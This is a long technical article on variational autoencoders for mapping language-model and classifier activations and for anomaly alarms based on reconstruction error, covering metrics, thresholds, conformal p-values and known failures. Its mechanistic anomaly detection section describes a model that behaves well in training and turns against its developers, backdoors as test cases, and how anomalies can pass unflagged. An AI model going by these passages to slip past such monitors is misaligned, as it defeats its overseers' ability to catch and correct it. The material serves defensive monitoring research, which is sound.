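A VAE also provides a rougher measure of distance without extra computation. According to *A Geometric Perspective on Variational Autoencoders* (2022), the encoder's standard deviations (σ) act as a local unit of distance. Two codes 0.1 apart are far from each other if σ is 0.01 and practically the same if σ is 0.5. This doesn't work with the loss used in 2019, because nothing in that loss stops σ from shrinking to zero.

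Other researchers change the training so that the map needs less correction. Nazari and colleagues add a penalty on the variance of log(det G), which pushes the decoder to magnify all areas equally. On handwritten digits, the penalty hardly changed the reconstruction error (0.0357 against 0.0356). *Learning Flat Latent Manifolds with VAEs* (2020) pushes G itself towards the same multiple of the identity matrix everywhere, so that straight-line distances on the map become meaningful. But if the activations lie on a strongly curved surface, no flat map can preserve all the distances along it.

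The choice of distance can greatly affect how well categories separate in the latent space. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) trained VAEs on images from three digit classes at a time, then grouped the codes with a standard clustering method. The groups scored between 65% and 78% against the true digits with straight-line distances, and between 81% and 94% with geodesic distances, which are measured through the decoder. The VAE had kept the digits apart, but straight-line distances missed much of that separation.

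### Maps from different random seeds

Refitting a VAE to the same activations with a new random seed gives a different map. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models* with data on gene activity in cells. Models trained from scratch produced similar clusters each time, but the relationships between the clusters varied significantly. It is therefore safer to conclude from a map that certain inputs form a group than that the group lies between two others.

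The 2019 finding about errors relies partly on the second kind of statement. Pardo and colleagues describe a 4, misclassified as a 2, whose point fell between the clusters for 4 and 2. A point can fall there only if the two clusters are neighbours. Ten categories form 45 pairs, but if each category occupies one connected region of the plane, at most 24 pairs can share a border. An image that is ambiguous between two categories without a common border has to land elsewhere, possibly in the middle of a third category's region.

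The arrangement varies because the training objective does not determine it. Any smooth, reversible rearrangement A of the latent space leaves the probabilities the model assigns to the data unchanged, provided the prior changes to match and the decoder undoes A before decoding. Some rearrangements, such as rotations, do not even change the normal prior. But the decoded surface stays the same, so the lengths of paths along it do too. Syrota and colleagues use this to prove that the data determine geodesic distances but can determine straight-line distances only if the surface has no curvature.

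The proof assumes that the decoder never gives two codes the same output, which an ordinary VAE does not guarantee. Syrota and colleagues therefore also ran an experiment, in which they trained 30 models with different seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test items in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. By this measure, geodesic distances varied less than straight-line ones, both for a model of handwritten digits that met the assumptions (t = −8.6) and for a VAE of face photographs that might not (t = −22.3). The drawback is the extra computation, since every geodesic distance needs its own optimisation and they trained eight decoders per model to account for uncertainty.

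Posterior collapse also depends on training choices, and a collapsed dimension can be hard to spot on a plot. If its KL term is below 0.01 nats, the encoder's mean lies within about 0.14 of zero, but plotting software that fits the axes to the data will stretch that band across the plot. It is safer to use the same scale on both axes and report the KL term for each dimension.

### Measuring what a map preserves

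A simple test is the share of variance explained on activations that the VAE did not see in training:

explained variance = 1 − Σᵢ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation vector. The score is 0 if the decoder always returns h̄ and 1 if reconstruction is perfect. Two dimensions often preserve little of the variance, as Fernando and Guitchounts found with the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that the variance in those layers is spread over more principal components than in the late ones.

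A map that explains little of the variance can still be useful, because the property of interest may account for only a small part of it. A high percentage can also be misleading. Suppose one of 100 vectors lies at a squared distance of 10,000 from the mean and the others at about 2. A map that reproduces the outlier and returns the mean for every other vector explains 98% of the variance.

Other measures check whether neighbours stay neighbours. For each of N inputs, list its k nearest neighbours among the activations and its k nearest on the map. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are close on the map but not among the activations. Continuity penalises lost neighbours, which are close among the activations but not on the map. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives the formulas:

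trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σ (r(i, j) − k), summed over the false neighbours j of each input i

continuity = 1 − [2 / (Nk(2N − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σ (s(i, j) − k), summed over the lost neighbours j of each input i

The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the closest input to i among the activations, 2 if it is the second closest, and so on. The rank s(i, j) is defined the same way for distances on the map. With N = 10 and k = 2, the factor in front of the sums is 1/130. If the only false neighbour on the map is the seventh closest among the activations, trustworthiness is 1 − 5/130, or 0.96. If the input it displaced is third closest on the map, continuity is 1 − 1/130, or 0.99.

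For large N and small k, randomly scattered points have an expected trustworthiness of about 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is only halfway between chance and a perfect score. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* argues for comparing a map with the underlying signal instead of the noisy data, since a map can otherwise score well by reproducing noise, but the true signal in activations is unknown.

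These scores mean most next to those of PCA with the same number of dimensions. PCA is quick and gives the same map every time, apart from possible mirror images, so a VAE should have to beat it. Nazari and colleagues made such a comparison for two-dimensional maps of raw images of handwritten digits, using plain autoencoders:

| Method | Trustworthiness | Map neighbours that are true neighbours | Rank correlation of all distances |
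|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.75 | 12% | 0.52 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.93 | 32% | 0.44 |
| Geometric autoencoder | 0.94 | 36% | 0.40 |
| UMAP | 0.95 | 40% | 0.34 |

The autoencoders preserved neighbourhoods far better than PCA, but PCA better preserved the overall order of distances and had the best average rank on that measure across five datasets. Which method is more faithful therefore depends on whether the reader cares about a point's neighbours or the layout of the whole map. One map scored 0.93 for trustworthiness even though about two thirds of the neighbours it showed were not true neighbours. These figures may not carry over to activation VAEs.

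### Structure from the model or from the data

Even on a faithful map of activations, clusters of digits may reflect what the classifier learned, or only the fact that images of the same digit look alike. *Latent Space Oddity* shows that a VAE fitted to raw images, with no classifier involved, already separates digits to a considerable extent. Measuring what the classifier adds therefore requires fitting the same VAE to the raw inputs and comparing how well the two maps separate the categories.

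A second control uses an untrained copy of the subject model, with the same architecture but random weights. Wide layers with random weights tend to preserve much of the similarity between inputs, so groups in the data can persist through a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a brain scan of a dead salmon, analysed with the usual methods, seemed to show a response to photographs of people. The paper reports that when BERT, an early language model, was run with randomised weights on 300 sentences from film reviews, several principal components of the activations still correlated with whether the review was positive.

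That example is deliberately easy to dismiss, because it involved testing many correlations without correcting for their number. Researchers who try several layers, seeds and colour schemes and publish the clearest map run the same risk. The paper focuses more on effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. Correcting for the number of tests would not catch these. Researchers have also reported features that look interpretable from sparse autoencoders fitted to randomised transformers.

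The test compares the trained model with B untrained copies, fitting a new VAE to each, on a score chosen in advance, such as how often a point's nearest neighbour on the map has the same category. If b of the copies score at least as high as the trained model, the standard p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B). With 19 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other comparisons for narrower questions, such as randomising a single block of layers, using partly trained versions of the model, or rotating the activations at random. A rotation should leave a latent map almost unchanged, so it is a better test of claims about individual units, such as the sorting in the 2019 study.

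Pardo and colleagues recorded the digit classifier's activations over 30 cycles of its training and fit one VAE to the whole record. Images of different digits moved further apart as training went on, which is good evidence that the classifier's training contributed to the clusters. This result does not measure how much of the separation was there from the start, and the paper does not report maps of raw inputs or of an untrained classifier, or a comparison with PCA.

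### Other projections of language-model activations

The PCA and UMAP plots that Ning and colleagues made from GPT-2 and LLaMA, using passages from old books, illustrate these problems in language models. In the clearest result, the updates that attention steps and feed-forward steps added to the residual stream in the middle layers occupied separate regions of the plots.

This result passes two of the tests above. It appeared with both methods and every time they reran UMAP, which involves random choices. The layout of the LLaMA plots was less stable. In some runs, a few outliers squeezed nearly all the other points into a small area. This happened almost every time they fitted UMAP to 500,000 vectors and less often with 100,000, and a full day of adjusting the settings did not fix it. They did not repeat the plots with untrained models, so the separation could partly reflect the architecture.

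Much of what Ning and colleagues saw depended on how they prepared the activations. The first token of a sequence had activations so large that they could hide all other structure, so the team often left it out. Activations also grew from layer to layer, so for the plots comparing layers they rescaled every vector to length 1. For many of the PCA plots, they first averaged over passages or positions. Averaging makes patterns easier to see, but it also removes the variation between individual inputs that a map for spotting errors would need. In an activation VAE fitted to unprepared data from all positions, differences between positions could also obscure the content of the text.

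To look beyond two dimensions, Ning and colleagues also reduced the activations to six principal components and plotted all 15 pairs. In GPT-2, token position formed a clear pattern in every plot, which fits earlier findings that the model represents position as a helix in many dimensions. In LLaMA, a long tail of early positions led into a dense cloud, but only in plots of the leading components. They could not tell whether this pattern came from how LLaMA encodes position or from attention outputs growing more alike as the preceding text gets longer.

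## The case for reconstruction error as an alarm

An alarm needs only one number per input, so the VAE can have 32 or 200 latent dimensions instead of the two used for a readable map. Reconstruction error is a candidate for that number because a VAE has to pass each activation vector through a much smaller latent space. It can therefore reconstruct its training data well only by learning which activations tend to occur together. If the training data are all normal, it learns only the regularities of normal activity, and it should make large errors on activations that break them.

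Suppose a subject model has two units, and on normal inputs the second is always twice the first. An autoencoder with one latent dimension can reconstruct (1, 2) exactly. On an unusual input the activations are (1, −2). Both values are within their normal ranges, so checking each unit separately would find nothing. But the nearest point the decoder can produce is (−0.6, −1.2), which gives a squared error of 3.2.

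Kent (2021) makes the same argument with images in *DOODLER*. If a VAE trained on photographs of dogs receives an aeroplane, its encoder must represent a jet engine using features such as fur length and ear size, so its decoder produces a strange dog. Kent also explains why the training data should not include anomalies. A classifier that separates dogs from everything else would need pictures of everything else, and it could miss any category left out. Kent considers it reasonable to assume that unfamiliar inputs have larger reconstruction errors, but this assumption fails when an anomaly fits the regularities that the VAE has learned.

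Engineers already use such alarms on machines. Sabzehi and Rollins (2024), in *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring*, fitted a plain autoencoder to driving data from NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. In 850 metres of new driving, it flagged six short stretches. In five of them, the rover had dropped off a rock, an event that human operators often miss, and the sixth was a false alarm. The engineers had not labelled any examples of such drops. They did not consider drops from small rocks dangerous, so someone still has to decide whether the unusual events an alarm flags matter.

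### Mechanistic anomaly detection

AI safety researchers want this kind of alarm because they can't list in advance every way a model might misbehave. In a podcast interview with Mark Xu, Filan (2023) described the aim as detecting bad behaviour without having to know exactly what it looks like. Xu had developed the idea with Paul Christiano, who set it out in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

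In Christiano's example, a model predicts that security cameras will show a diamond in a vault over the next hour. Usually it predicts this because the diamond will still be there. But if a robber is about to swap the diamond for a good fake, an accurate model will predict the same images. We can't tell the two cases apart from the output, but the model presumably reaches its prediction differently in each. Christiano therefore proposed finding the normal reason for the prediction on cases without tampering, then checking whether that reason still applies to each new input.

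Ordinary outlier detection looks for strange inputs, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model processes abnormally, even if they look ordinary. A strange input that the model processes in its usual way is not a mechanistic anomaly.

Christiano most wants to detect a model that behaves well in training because it has concluded that it must, and then turns against its developers once it is in use. If an alarm went off when the model turned, the developers could shut it down and retrain it on the flagged input. Christiano accepts that this won't always be enough, because the shutdown itself might cause a catastrophe, or people might be unable to judge the input even after the alarm.

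Backdoors provide a test case because a model with a backdoor has two known mechanisms for the same kind of output, which makes it easy to check whether a detector can tell them apart. The detector receives the input that contains the trigger. ARC expects this task to be far easier than determining whether a model has a backdoor without such an input.

Christiano's plan was to find a formal explanation of the model's normal behaviour and test whether it covered the new case, but in 2022 ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of such an explanation. Using an autoencoder's reconstruction error replaces the explanation with statistics. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) state the hypothesis behind this substitution, which is that anomalous examples produce network behaviour that is a statistical outlier from normal behaviour.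 However, a French sentence can produce unusual activations for an innocent reason, and an abnormal mechanism can produce activations that look ordinary.

### The detection procedure

A researcher first collects trusted inputs and splits them into a fitting set, which trains the VAE, and a calibration set, which sets the threshold. Related inputs, such as passages from one document, should stay in the same set so that the VAE isn't trained on near-copies of the calibration data.

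The next choice is which layers and token positions to use. Some layers are more useful than others. *DUP* (2025), a backdoor detector that uses Mahalanobis distance, ranks layers by how well they separate the classes and keeps only the best few. This ranking requires classes, which open-ended text generation doesn't have. EleutherAI's *mad research update* compared detectors based on activations with detectors based on attribution patching, a way of estimating how changes to a model's activations would affect its output. The activation detectors were the most accurate, but some of the attribution detectors depended less on the choice of layer.

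The activations need scaling because squared error gives the most weight to the dimensions with the largest values. Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, one with a standard deviation of 100 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. An error of a tenth of a standard deviation in the large dimension adds 100 to the squared error, while an error of five standard deviations in any other dimension adds 25. Large values at particular positions cause a similar problem, as Ning and colleagues found with the first token of a sequence.

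The usual remedy is to standardise each dimension j:

xⱼ = (hⱼ − mⱼ) / √(sⱼ² + c)

Here mⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation on the fitting set, and c is a small constant that keeps the standardised values of nearly constant dimensions from becoming very large. New inputs must go through the same formula with the same mⱼ and sⱼ. After standardising, the average variance along the principal components is 1, so a linear VAE with its decoder variance fixed at 1 would discard every component with below-average variance. Rescaling each vector to length 1 is another option, but it removes the vector's length, which may be what is abnormal.

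Some dimensions can still dominate the error after the inputs are scaled. Sabzehi and Rollins rescaled all 322 of their features to run from 0 to 1, yet acceleration features dominated all six alarms. They trained a second autoencoder without those features, and more than a third of its alarms were moments when the suspension lifted wheels off the ground. Another solution, which doesn't require removing features, is to divide each dimension's error by its typical size on held-out trusted data.

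For their language-model comparison, Keenan and colleagues trained a VAE for 100 passes over the data in batches of 64, with a KL weight of 1. To score a new input, the researcher runs the subject model on it, scales the recorded activations with the stored constants, encodes and decodes them, and measures the reconstruction error. If the detector covers every token, the researcher also has to combine the errors into a single score. The maximum is sensitive to a brief anomaly, but it tends to grow with prompt length, so long, harmless prompts will raise more false alarms unless the researcher corrects for length.

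Combining layers raises a similar problem, because errors in different layers have different scales. One can subtract each layer's mean error on the calibration set, divide by the standard deviation, and take the average or the maximum over layers. The threshold has to come from the combined score. If eight layers each have their own alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate, and the false alarms are independent, at least one alarm will go off for 7.7% of normal inputs.

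### Four scores from one VAE

The simplest score a fitted VAE provides is the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is decoded from the encoder's mean μ.

An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*, proposed a score that uses the VAE's probabilities. They draw L codes z₁ to z_L from the encoder's distribution. For each code, the decoder gives a mean and a variance for every dimension of the data. They compute the probability density of the actual data under each of these L distributions and take the average. A low value signals an anomaly. (One sentence in their paper has this the wrong way round, but their algorithm flags low values.)

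Their algorithm averages the densities, while their text describes an average of log densities. For activations, only the second is practical. In 4,096 standardised dimensions with a decoder variance of 1, a typical density is about e⁻⁵⁸⁰⁰, which a computer's standard number format rounds to zero. With the sign reversed so that high values mean anomaly, the score is

−(1/L) Σₗ log p(h|zₗ) = (1/L) Σₗ Σⱼ [(hⱼ − ĥₗⱼ)² / (2vₗⱼ) + ½ ln(2πvₗⱼ)],

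where ĥₗⱼ and vₗⱼ are the decoder's mean and variance for dimension j given code zₗ.

Unlike plain squared error, this score divides each dimension's squared error by the decoder variance, so errors count less in dimensions that the VAE always reconstructs roughly and more in those it usually gets right. The score also depends on the spread of the encoder's distribution, because the codes are random draws. If the decoder is linear and moves the activations 3 units for each unit of z, sampling adds 0.09 to the expected squared error for an input encoded with σ = 0.1, and 9 for an input encoded with σ = 1. An and Cho assume that anomalies have the greater spread. If the decoder variance is the same for every dimension and input, and the code is always the mean, the score ranks inputs exactly as squared error does.

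The third score is the KL term alone, which measures how far an input's code is from the prior. It takes less computation because it doesn't need the decoder, but it doesn't reflect anything the encoder discards.

The fourth is the full VAE loss, which adds the KL term to An and Cho's negative log density. It is an upper bound on −log p(h), so a high value suggests that the activations are improbable under the VAE's model of normal data. The bound is looser where the encoder is inaccurate, which may help detection because the encoder was not trained on unfamiliar inputs.

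A small, exactly solvable VAE shows how much the choice matters. Its decoder maps one latent number z to activations with mean (2z, 0) and variances 1 and 0.01. Normal activations have a standard deviation of about 2.2 in the first dimension, h₁, and 0.1 in the second. The ideal encoder gives μ = 0.4h₁ and σ² = 0.2. The table compares an ordinary input with one 3.6 standard deviations from the mean in the first dimension and another 10 standard deviations from the mean in the second.

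| Score | Ordinary (1, 0.1) | Far out in the first dimension (8, 0) | Far out in the second (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.05 | 2.56 | 1.04 |
| Negative log reconstruction probability | 0.46 | 1.22 | 49.96 |
| KL term | 0.48 | 5.52 | 0.48 |
| Full loss | 0.94 | 6.74 | 50.44 |

Squared error ranks the two anomalies in the wrong order because it doesn't account for the fact that the second dimension hardly ever varies. The KL term doesn't separate the worse anomaly from the ordinary input. Only the full loss is far higher for both anomalies than for the ordinary input and ranks them correctly. Standardising the activations first would fix much of the problem with squared error.

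The full loss can be misleadingly high for complicated normal inputs, because they need more information in the code and so have higher KL terms. For such data, *Deep Generative Model using Unregularized Score for Anomaly Detection with Heterogeneous Complexity* (2018) proposes a score without the regularising terms. The same problem could arise with prompts, because a long legal question may take more nats to encode than a greeting.

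An and Cho tested their score on handwritten digits, treating one digit at a time as the anomaly and leaving it out of training. For nine of the ten digits, their VAE had a higher AUROC than a plain autoencoder scored by reconstruction error, for example 0.92 against 0.87 for the digit 2. The comparison changed both the network and the score, so it does not show which caused the improvement. When the digit 1 was the anomaly, both methods did far worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.14, apparently because a 1 is easy to build from the strokes of other digits.

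They also argued that a probability makes thresholds objective, since 1% means the same for any data. That holds for probabilities, but for continuous data such as activations the score is a density, which depends on the units. For example, multiplying two-dimensional activations by ten divides every density by a hundred. The threshold therefore has to come from data, whichever score one uses.

### Setting the threshold

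The simplest way to set the threshold is to use a percentile of the scores on trusted data. If the alarm should go off for 1% of normal inputs, the threshold is the 99th percentile. Keenan and colleagues suggest this method, using 5% of normal inputs as an example. They also mention a threshold that adapts to recent scores. It would follow gradual changes in how people use the model, but many anomalies in a short time would raise the threshold and could hide later ones.

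The scores used to set the threshold must come from trusted inputs that were not in the VAE's training data. Training fits the VAE's weights to accidental features of that data, so its errors there are too small. As an extreme example, PCA with 32 components can perfectly reconstruct any 33 vectors it is fitted to. A threshold based on those vectors would be zero, and almost every new input would set off the alarm.

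Sabzehi and Rollins set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile of errors on the training data. They saw no sign of overfitting, but they split their data into four-second windows that started one second apart and picked the validation windows at random. Most of these overlapped heavily with training windows, which weakened the check. The bias may have been small with about half a million samples, but a VAE fitted to a few thousand prompts can overfit more easily.

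A conformal p-value turns the percentile into an exact statement. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study it for any anomaly score. With n calibration scores s₁ to sₙ and a new score s, where high means anomalous, it is

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at least as high as s) / (n + 1).

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. An alarm that goes off when p ≤ t therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most t. This holds for any score and any distribution, so a poor VAE makes the alarm miss anomalies but does not break the limit on false alarms. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) adds a lower limit on the false-alarm probability for continuous scores. With 999 calibration inputs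 and t = 0.01, the two limits are equal, so the rate is exactly 1%.

Cai and Koutsoukos leave the 1 in the numerator out of their formula for camera images, so an image that scores above every calibration image gets a p-value of zero. With 99 calibration images, that happens to one normal image in a hundred. The correct formula never gives a p-value below 1/(n + 1), so a lower alarm threshold requires more calibration data. With the 313 trusted prompts of Keenan and colleagues, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.0032, so an alarm set at 0.001 could never go off.

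The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a researcher has only one. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, the true false-alarm rate varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but using them means catching fewer anomalies.

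The guarantee also assumes that normal inputs during use resemble the calibration inputs. Johnston and colleagues use easy questions in their trusted sets and hard ones in their tests, to imitate situations where people can check only the easy cases. In one set of science questions, more than 99% of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false". A detector calibrated on the easy questions could raise an alarm at nearly every hard one, even if the model was behaving normally.

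Averaging reconstruction error over many inputs could reveal a suspicious user or data source even when no single prompt stands out. Kent compares the average error over a stream of inputs with the normal average. If single errors are only half a standard deviation too high, the average over 100 independent inputs is five standard errors too high. Calibration needs care here too, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's test, a standard way to combine p-values, would flag 20.5% of normal batches instead of the intended 5% if the calibration set is large and the batch is three times its size.

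Cai and Koutsoukos combine evidence in two stages. They draw several codes for each camera image, compute a p-value for each reconstruction, and merge the p-values into one number that is large if many of them are small. They then add up the excess over time and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. In 200 simulated drives, 92 of which had heavier rain than the training data, a version with ten draws per image detected all 92 and raised no false alarms, with a delay of just under a second. They chose the settings by searching for a short delay and do not describe separate test drives, so the result may be optimistic. Reconstructions of the same image are also not independent evidence, since they share whatever is odd about that image.

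### Rare anomalies

When anomalies are rare, most alerts from even a well-calibrated alarm can be false. If 100 of 1,000,000 prompts are anomalous, an alarm that detects 90% of anomalies and goes off for 1% of normal prompts will flag 90 anomalous prompts and 9,999 normal ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal prompts | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
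| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. If anomalies made up half of all prompts, as Kent assumes for the test images, 98.9% of the same detector's alarms would be real. The AUROC would be the same in both cases.

An and Cho report results on a dataset of network connections in which one type of attack had only 520 examples, against nearly a million normal connections in the test data. The AUROC for this attack was 0.92, but the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over thresholds, was 0.0096.

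One response is to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The standard method sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, where q is the acceptable share, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected share below q for conformal p-values, even though they are not independent. But the threshold is strict. To flag 100 prompts out of a million with q = 0.1, all 100 need p-values of 0.00001 or less. That requires at least 99,999 calibration prompts, and the anomalies must score higher than nearly all of them.

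Reconstruction error is more practical as a first filter. The alarm in the table reduces a million prompts to about 10,000 and raises the share of anomalies among them from one in 10,000 to one in 112. A slower, better test can then examine those prompts. Keenan and colleagues envisage running a fast activation detector first and then their own method. On Gemma 2 2B, the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt and their method took 12. At those speeds, running their method on all million prompts would take one GPU 139 days. Running the filter on them would take 28 hours, and running their method on the flagged prompts would take another 34.

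If the second test also had a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, few enough for people to read them all. The second test would help less the more its mistakes overlapped with the first's. Keenan and colleagues expect the two kinds of detector to make different mistakes because theirs does not use activations, but they leave measuring the overlap to future work.

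A filter can also be useful without a second test. Johnston and colleagues suggest removing flagged episodes from a model's training data. Losing 1% of normal episodes does little harm, and removing most of the anomalous ones weakens whatever the model would have learned from them. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors could be effective when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detection and evaluation. In high-stakes uses, the main problem is the ten anomalies that set off no alarm, because they never reach a later test.

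## The case that low reconstruction error does not mean normal

An alarm based on reconstruction error misses any anomaly that the autoencoder reproduces well. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, prove that for linear autoencoders such anomalies can lie arbitrarily far from the training data, and they found similar anomalies in trained nonlinear networks. Their proof applies to any data, including activations. Their experiments used plain autoencoders on points in the plane and images of digits, so the results are only indirect evidence about activation VAEs.

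### Zero error far from the data

The proof starts with PCA. Subtract the mean from the data, and let V be the matrix whose columns are the k principal directions that PCA keeps. PCA encodes a vector h as Vᵀh and rebuilds it as VVᵀh. Now take any vector a = Vc, where c is a list of k numbers of any size. The columns of V have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix, and

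VVᵀa = VVᵀVc = Vc = a.

The reconstruction is exact, however large the numbers in c are.

The second step shows that a can be far from every training vector x. The difference between x and its reconstruction is perpendicular to the subspace that PCA keeps, and a lies in that subspace, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x − a‖² = ‖x − VVᵀx‖² + ‖VVᵀx − a‖².

The distance from a to x is therefore at least the distance from a to the reconstruction of x. The reconstructions of a finite dataset lie in a bounded region, so moving a far enough outside that region makes its distance from all of them as large as we like.

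A linear autoencoder has the same fault. At its optimum, the encoder computes AVᵀh for some invertible matrix A, and the decoder multiplies the result by VA⁻¹. A and A⁻¹ cancel, so the reconstruction is again VVᵀh. Bias terms only account for the mean.

Suppose that normal activations lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An autoencoder with one latent dimension reproduces them perfectly, but its decoder can produce any point on the infinite line through them. The vector (10, 10) therefore has zero reconstruction error, even though it is almost 13 units from the nearest normal activation. The vector (0.5, 1.0) is much closer to the normal data, but its reconstruction is (0.75, 0.75), which gives a squared error of 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Reconstruction error thus ranks (0.5, 1.0) as more anomalous than (10, 10).

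### The same fault in nonlinear networks

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In the diagonal example, an encoder can compute z = max(0, h₁ + h₂) and the decoder can return (z/2, z/2). This autoencoder reconstructs all the normal data exactly, but it also reconstructs (10, 10) exactly. It reconstructs (−10, −10) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 200. Along the diagonal, the ReLU therefore produces reconstruction error only for negative points.

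Bouman and Heskes expect larger ReLU networks to behave similarly. They argue that no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data, so the network acts as a linear one there. They trained small autoencoders with one latent dimension on points in the plane. With 100 points from a single normal distribution, the error in an area well outside the data was lower than in much of the area the data occupied. In one direction the encoder and decoder no longer matched perfectly, but the errors there were still too low to detect anomalies reliably. The areas of near-perfect reconstruction were even larger when the points followed a parabola.

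Sigmoid units squash any input into a fixed range, so they cannot extrapolate without limit. When a sigmoid autoencoder was fitted to one cluster, the region of low error closely matched the data. With two clusters, a band of low error also appeared between them. Many points in the band had a lower error than many of the normal points, though none had a lower error than all of them.

A one-dimensional case shows why such a band is hard to avoid. Suppose that normal activations lie near 0 and near 1, and that the whole autoencoder computes

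f(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(h − 0.5))).

It returns almost exactly 0 for an input of 0 and almost exactly 1 for an input of 1. For an input of 0.25 it returns about 0.007, which gives a squared error of 0.059. But for 0.5 it returns 0.5, with no error. A steeper curve would narrow the band of low error around 0.5 without removing it. Any continuous function that pulls points just above 0 down towards 0 and points just below 1 up towards 1 must return some input between them unchanged. Low errors between clusters would be a serious weakness in an alarm for a classifier's mistakes, since misclassified images tended to fall between clusters on the 2019 latent maps.

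*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem that arises when the trusted data contains several kinds of input. Suppose some normal inputs activate only the first of two units and the rest activate only the second. The normal vectors then lie on two lines. A linear autoencoder that reproduces both lines must also reproduce the whole plane containing them, including (5, 5), where both units are active. Shrinking the latent space to one dimension causes false alarms instead, because the autoencoder can no longer reproduce both lines. A nonlinear network could reproduce only the two lines, but an ordinary reconstruction loss is no lower when it does. In a language model, the two units might represent two topics that are both common in the trusted prompts but never occur together.

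### Constructed digits and real anomalies

Bouman and Heskes then trained a convolutional autoencoder with two latent dimensions on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They laid a grid over the latent space, decoded each grid point into an image and measured how well the autoencoder reproduced that image. One point outside the training codes gave an image with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reproduced real digit. The image shared some strokes with the training digits but did not look like any of them.

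They repeated the search with an autoencoder trained on the digits 0 and 1. Where the two groups met, the search found a mixture of a 0 and a 1 with an error of 0.022, compared with 1.61 for the real digit with the lowest error. The low errors are not explained by copying the input, which neither autoencoder could do with only two latent dimensions.

These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat. The decoder produced the constructed images, so they contained only detail that the autoencoder can represent. Real digits also have small irregularities that the autoencoder cannot encode in two numbers, so a decoded image of an ordinary 4 might have a much lower error than any real 4. The important finding is that some of the low-error images were not digits. Others were harmless. The search found unusually slanted 1s at the edge of the group of 1s, and most people would accept these as normal.

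Yamaç and colleagues tested the same design on real anomalies, which nobody had constructed to fool the detector. They again used 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits and treated the other seven as anomalies. The detector worked fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.866 using two latent dimensions and 0.893 using nine. It did worse on the digit 1, which it reconstructed with small errors, as An and Cho's VAE had.

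*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes a plain autoencoder in particle physics that failed almost completely on anomalies not designed to defeat it. The normal data were simulated jets of particles from top quarks, described by eight features, and the anomalies were jets that also contained hypothetical dark matter particles. The AUROC rose early in training, then fell as the autoencoder got better at reproducing normal jets, and ended close to 0.5. Reducing the latent space from six dimensions to as few as two made no real difference.

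A lower reconstruction error on trusted data is therefore not evidence of a better anomaly detector. A researcher with no anomalies to test on would have seen the training loss fall steadily and had no reason to stop when detection was best.

### Whether a VAE escapes

The KL term solves the problem in the diagonal example. If normal inputs are spread evenly along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the latent code of a linear VAE with a decoder variance of 0.001 measures how many standard deviations an input lies from the mean along that diagonal. The code of (10, 10) is about 33, which practically never occurs under the prior. The table omits terms that are the same for every input.

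| Input | Squared error | KL term | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), normal | 0.00002 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 1.0) | 0.125 | 0.4 | 62.9 |
| (10, 10) | 0.0065 | 538.2 | 541.5 |

The squared error of (10, 10) is slightly above zero because the KL term pulls reconstructions towards the mean. It is still far lower than that of (0.5, 1.0), so a VAE scored by reconstruction error alone misses much the same kinds of anomaly as PCA. The full loss ranks the three inputs correctly.

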